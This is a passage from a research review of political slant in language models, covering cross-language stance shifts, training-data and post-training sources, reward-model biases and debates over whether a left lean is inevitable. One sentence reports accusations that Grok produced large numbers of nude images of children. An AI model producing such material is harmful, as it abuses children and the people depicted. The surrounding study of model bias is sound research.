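The neutral baseline cancels in the subtraction. If forced choice creates the lean, $G_a$ should shrink to almost nothing when the questions include a neutral option. If the lean comes from models adapting to whoever seems to be asking, $G_a$ should be near zero whenever both requests come from the same stated person. If neutrality depends on how political a request looks, the essays should be close to balanced and the stories should lean. More than one explanation could hold at once, and the sizes of the changes would then show how much each contributes.

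The researcher should report $G_a$ for each issue as well as the average, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. If a base model is available, running the same requests on it, rewritten as text to continue, would help show whether post-training caused the gap.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues already have much of the necessary material. Their multiple-choice questions include a neutral midpoint, and they tested contested terms and assumptions with both multiple-choice questions and free text. But they tested the descriptions of users only with multiple-choice questions. Repeating that part in free text would be an easy way to find out whether a model that changes its answers for a user described as conservative also changes its essays.

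## How far the slant is shared across models and where it comes from

In IssueBench, models from rival companies produced English text with nearly the same mix of stances. The similarity could come from training on much the same web pages or from similar choices in post-training. Most of the evidence so far comes from English prompts about US politics, so this section first looks at other languages and other countries' disputes.

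### Across developers and languages

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them international, such as Kashmir, Tibet and the war in Ukraine. They asked each question directly in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. They then tried adding an argument against that stance, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question, and translating it into the language of the countries involved.

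All nine models gave the same answer to the direct question on 11 of the issues. For example, they all sided with Ukraine and agreed that US foreign policy is imperialist. But they also all agreed that women should have the same rights as men, as most people would, so agreement between models isn't always a sign of shared slant. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (55%), none of the changes altered the model's stance.

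Translation had a slightly larger effect than any other change. It changed the stance 30 times in the seven models that could answer translated questions, compared with 27 times for an opposing argument. Only 18 of the issues had translations, so the count may understate the effect of language. But seven of those had versions in two languages, which gave each model two chances to change. On these seven, the models took opposite sides in the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when the question was in Greek, and with Türkiye when it was in Turkish.

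Many of these were forced-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to free text.

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, found that slant also varies with language within one country. They asked 13 models for opinions on the Political Compass statements in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. Most models came out on the liberal left, but their answers were more authoritarian than their English ones. GPT models, for instance, moved from the libertarian left in English to the authoritarian left.

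Part of that shift may come from the statements, which the researchers adapted to Pakistani culture for the five languages but kept in their original wording for English. They also had four models generate roughly 440,000 headlines, but the models were steered, so the headlines don't show a default lean.

The left lean also appears in Germany. *Large Means Left* (2025), which used the German voting guide Wahl-O-Mat, found that larger and newer models leaned further left and that the language of the statements affected the results. It found no significant effect of the country where a model was made.

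### Exceptions and unstable rankings

A model's country of origin matters more when the question is about that country. DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five of Alali and colleagues' questions about China, while most of the other models opposed it. Only DeepSeek's answer on human rights in Xinjiang changed when the prompt was altered, and it did so under two of the four alterations. Chinese models also refuse more often on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites refusal rates of around 33% on these subjects.

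Grok is the other recurring exception. It was to the right of its rivals in PoliticsBench and NewsBench and on several Swedish issues, and Aldahoul and colleagues found that Grok models gave the most conservative survey answers on average. But US readers rated a 2025 version of Grok the most left-leaning of five models.

A model can rank very differently on two tests, even when the same researchers run both. When Aldahoul and colleagues had models vote on bills in Congress, GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative. When the models answered survey questions as voters, it was among the most liberal, well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Claude 4.6 Sonnet was one of the most conservative models on the survey.

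The measure also affects how widely shared the lean appears to be. All 41 models in the survey comparison fell on the Democratic side, but on the main scale for Congress, the models were spread across nearly the whole gap between the parties, possibly because a short description of a bill gives a model much less information than a survey question that names a policy.

### Changes over time

Metaxa and Engler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that researchers should monitor models continuously rather than rely on occasional audits. Companies can change a model, its system prompt or its safety filters without announcing it, and researchers who didn't record a chatbot's answers before the change can't recover them later.

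Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, sends models the same queries about hundreds of topics every week. In August 2025, its measurements suggested that GPT-4.1 had begun to refuse more queries related to Israel. A month later, while Texas legislators were debating restrictions on abortion medication, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose and then returned to normal within a week. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that they can't tell from these data what caused the changes.

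An audit run that week would have given a misleading picture of GPT-5. Refusals are easy to track, but slant in free text would be harder. If a company updates the model used as a judge halfway through, the scores for the same texts may change. Researchers would need to keep an old judge running or rescore the saved texts each time.

### What training data contributes

The language results suggest that models pick up political attitudes from their training documents. When a model answers in Polish, it draws more on text by Polish writers, whose views on abortion differ on average from those of Swedish writers.

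Walker and Timoneda (2024), in *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models*, tested this with two OpenAI models that are now obsolete. They had each model complete the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is" 500 times in each of three languages. Two people labelled the completions. The table shows the estimated share that were liberal.

| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
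| Polish | 43% | 57% |
| English | 49% | 96% |
| Swedish | 53% | 67% |

The gap between Polish and Swedish was about ten points in both models. The pattern was similar for Catalan independence. GPT-3.5's completions were negative about it 31% of the time in Catalan and 61% of the time in Spanish. These results come from generated text, although the labels depended mainly on the first few words.

Walker and Timoneda attribute the gap between languages to the training data and the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to OpenAI's later filtering. The first explanation is more convincing, because the two models also had different training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of filtering. The very large rise in English does fit the filtering explanation, since OpenAI had concentrated its efforts on English.

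In some languages, governments supply much of the web text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million articles from state media, reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Governments can also influence answers through search. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports that when users ask in their national language, AI systems cite their country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. This is because the systems cite state outlets almost exactly in proportion to their traffic but cite commercial outlets less than their traffic would predict.

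*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined the English training documents of three open models. Two language models classified random samples of the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither.

| Training data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
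| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Post-training OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Few of the documents are political, but in every dataset the political ones lean left, most strongly in the post-training data. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. A count of articles from left-wing and right-wing news sites, which needed no classifier, also showed a left lean in three of the four pretraining datasets.

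Ceron and colleagues then compared the stance of the documents on eight policy areas with the models' answers to statements from European voting guides, and found an average correlation of 0.88. The pretraining datasets resemble each other even more closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well. The match is therefore not strong evidence that the data cause the lean. The researchers describe the link as an association and don't claim that changing the data would change the model.

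*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news or Reddit posts from the left, centre or right. Left-wing text generally moved the models left on the Political Compass Test, and right-wing text moved them right. Most of the shifts were small. The largest was in RoBERTa after training on left-wing Reddit posts, from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social axis that runs from −10 to 10. Political text in pretraining can therefore cause a lean, at least on a questionnaire, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the lean in current models comes from such text.

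### What post-training contributes

Comparing a base model with the assistant that a company made from it isolates the effect of post-training. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) tested both versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 12 political scales. On average, the assistant scored further left than the base model by 11% of a scale's range.

That average depends heavily on one scale, which measures sexism and shifted by 95%. Without it, the average shift is about 3%, and four of the 12 scales moved to the right. The base model strongly agreed with every statement on the sexism scale but got the most liberal score possible on a scale from the Pew Research Center, so it may have been repeating an answer rather than expressing conservative views.

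Neuman and colleagues also asked seven chatbots to estimate how much of their own lean came from fine-tuning, and the estimates again averaged 11%. The match means little because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model has no record of what each stage of training did to it.

Aldahoul and colleagues ran a stronger version of the comparison with three pairs of models. They asked each model policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 editions of a large US voter survey, five times with "support" as the first option and five times with "oppose" first. All three assistants were to the left of their base models:

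| Model | Leftward shift, 2022 questions | Leftward shift, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The three assistants scored about −2.75 on the 2022 questions, close to the average strong Democrat's −3.06. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces most of the lean or greatly amplifies it.

A base model's score is hard to interpret. The researchers dropped a fourth pair because its base model always picked the first option. The other three base models mostly gave the same answer in either order, but their answers were a near-even mix of liberal and conservative positions. A model that barely understood the questions would also score near the centre, which may be why Rozado's base models did. Llama's base model, by far the largest of the three, was already at −1.73 on the 2022 questions, and it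 shifted least. Perhaps larger base models express more of what they learned in pretraining, but one model is weak evidence for this.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, corrected for models that agree with everything. They took statements from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass Test and added a politically opposite version of each. If $B_R$ is the share of right-wing statements a model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, and $B_L$ is the same for left-wing statements, the score is

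$$\frac{B_R-B_L}{2}$$

A model that agrees with every statement has $B_R = B_L = 1$ and scores zero. This correction keeps indiscriminate agreement from being counted as a political lean, but a score of zero can then indicate either balance or confusion. Across 88,110 answers from 11 models, most of them in free text, base models scored near zero and assistants scored to the left.

All three comparisons scored reactions to political questions or statements. The evidence from ordinary generated text is more mixed. Trhlik and Stenetorp found a consistent slant in news articles only after instruction tuning, and Rozado found a mild left lean in text from base models and a stronger one in text from assistants. Tam found that post-training made a Llama model's text more balanced.

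Tam's examples suggest why these results are hard to compare. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank, and "The ACLU fights for" as if it were a member of that civil liberties group. A base model continues whatever kind of document the opening resembles, so its average lean depends on the openings researchers choose. Post-training gives the model a more uniform voice, which can be neutral or slanted. The assistants Aldahoul and colleagues studied were also more consistent than their base models, and about as consistent as strongly partisan voters.

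Post-training can create a lean without anyone intending it. Rozado suggests that the people who rate answers may follow the norms of their own culture or guess what their employer wants. There is little direct evidence from the post-training data. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's positions on US Supreme Court cases and the content of its post-training data. But the two datasets it examined had relevant documents for only 15 and 10 of the 32 cases, so the test could easily have missed a real link.

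Post-training may also explain why some models favour the country where they were made. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base and chat models from seven companies by making them choose between pairs of countries. After post-training, models from six of the seven had shifted towards the developer's own country or region. The French model Mistral became pro-France only when the prompts were in French.

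Bladon and Bent conclude that this bias comes from post-training, not pretraining, whereas Alali and colleagues take the effect of language as a sign that it comes from pretraining. Both could be partly right, because post-training might strengthen an attitude that was already more common in the French pretraining documents. That would explain why Mistral's preference appeared only in French.

Pretraining and post-training are also hard to separate because the first influences the second. Companies often use a reward model in post-training, which scores possible answers so that the assistant can learn to produce high-scoring ones. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma still favored different values after training on the same preference data. These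 were general values, not party positions, but the result means human raters don't fully control what post-training rewards.

### Does training on truth produce a left lean?

A left lean might also arise when developers train models to be truthful. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) by training reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained small, medium and large Pythia models on each of four datasets: science questions, claims from Wikipedia about people and places, questions that invite common misconceptions, and 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods written by other models.

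The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair contained a left-wing and a right-wing statement on the same topic, written by GPT-3.5 and similar in style and length. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-wing statements got higher scores on average, and the gap was usually larger in larger models.

Political content in the training facts might have caused the left lean, so the researchers removed what they found, which was about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others. The reward models might also have learned a superficial pattern, such as "not" appearing more often in both false statements and right-wing ones. To check, they trained a simple program that looked only at sequences of three words. It reproduced the left lean for the simple facts written by models but not for the other three sets, so style doesn't explain most of the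 result.

The pattern across topics doesn't fit very well with the explanation that the left is correct more often. The table shows the average score of right-wing statements minus that of left-wing statements in the reward models trained on facts, calculated from the published regression.

| Topic | Right minus left |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
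| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

If scientific facts caused the lean, we would expect a larger gap on climate change than on labour unions. It is also unclear what fact about the world would make a reward model favour the right on the death penalty.

The lean may also have already been in Pythia, and training on facts may have brought it out. The later finding that reward models inherit values from their base models makes this more plausible. Training the same Pythia models to prefer something unrelated to truth, such as correct spelling, would test whether the left lean still appears. GPT-3.5 may also have written more accurate or more natural statements for the left than for the right, which human fact-checkers could investigate.

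Fulay and colleagues also tested three existing reward models trained on human preferences, and all three favoured left-wing statements. None of these experiments measured generated text. Training an assistant with such a reward model could influence what the assistant writes, but the study did not test this.

### The argument that a left lean is inevitable

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Developers who want a harmless model teach it to avoid hate speech, discrimination and exclusion. According to moral psychology, liberals emphasise care and fairness most, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Developers' guidelines don't mention those last three values. An honest model follows the best evidence, which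 people on the far right more often reject on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff therefore thinks that researchers who call the lean a fault are in effect arguing against safe models.

This explains why a developer might produce a left-leaning model without intending to. It doesn't show that the result is unavoidable, partly because "harm" has no fixed political side. Someone who believes that a fetus is a person sees abortion as a very serious harm, and a supporter of strict policing can point to the victims of crime. Avoiding harm leads to a liberal position only after someone has decided which harms count most. Hagendorff accepts that morality has no agreed ground truth and that a conservative version of alignment might stress other values. These concessions imply that the lean comes from current guidelines, not from harmlessness itself.

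The argument about honesty applies only to factual disputes, so it gives no reason for a model to favor higher taxes or write a weaker speech for one side. Much of Hagendorff's evidence concerns averages, such as lower inequality under left-wing governments or more flexible thinking among liberals. Even if these averages are accurate, they don't show which side is right about a particular policy.

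Some models are exceptions, which also counts against calling the lean "inevitable". Grok leans right, and Gemini's answers to the Washington Post were mostly balanced. A defender of the claim could say that Grok is less well aligned, and Metaxa and Engler note accusations that it produced large numbers of nude images of children. But Google also trains Gemini to be safe, and counting a model as badly aligned just because it is balanced would make the claim true by definition.

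Consistency training is also evidence that the slant isn't inevitable. It made Qwen treat the two sides more alike and made the model more helpful, which shows that developers can reduce the asymmetry without giving up useful answers. It doesn't prove that a model can be perfectly balanced, and Fisher and colleagues argue that none can be.

### Bias or accuracy

People who call the lean a defect object that a product used by people of all parties favours one of them on questions where voters legitimately disagree. Aldahoul and colleagues' survey results support this complaint. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were to the left of the average strong Democrat's, while only about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican's. Only a minority of US voters support positions further left than a strong Democrat's, so broadly shared norms can't explain them. These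 positions were most common on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models were between the two parties.

Neuman and colleagues think "bias" is often the wrong word. They reserve it for prejudice or distorted thinking and say that a political judgement can be free of both. They compare the models to the people choosing rules in Rawls's thought experiment, because a model has no class or race of its own to defend. The comparison goes too far, because a model has no personal interests but learned from people who do, and Neuman and colleagues themselves call the training data unrepresentative.

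Metaxa and Engler give a more practical reason for caution. They argue that misinformation is more widespread on the US right, so a model that tried to treat left and right equally might have to present false claims as one side of a debate. This is a good reason not to force balance on factual questions. A model that corrects more false claims from the right than from the left could be applying the same standard to both.

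The two camps may disagree less than they seem to, because a single text can contain facts, shared norms and contested judgements. An essay on climate change might say that human activity is warming the planet, that people should care about future generations, and that the US should ban new oil drilling. Balancing the claim about warming with a denial would make the essay less accurate, and few readers of any party would object to caring about future generations. Support for the drilling ban, however, depends on how a reader weighs jobs, energy prices and emissions, so neither scientific evidence nor concern for future generations can justify a model endorsing it by default.
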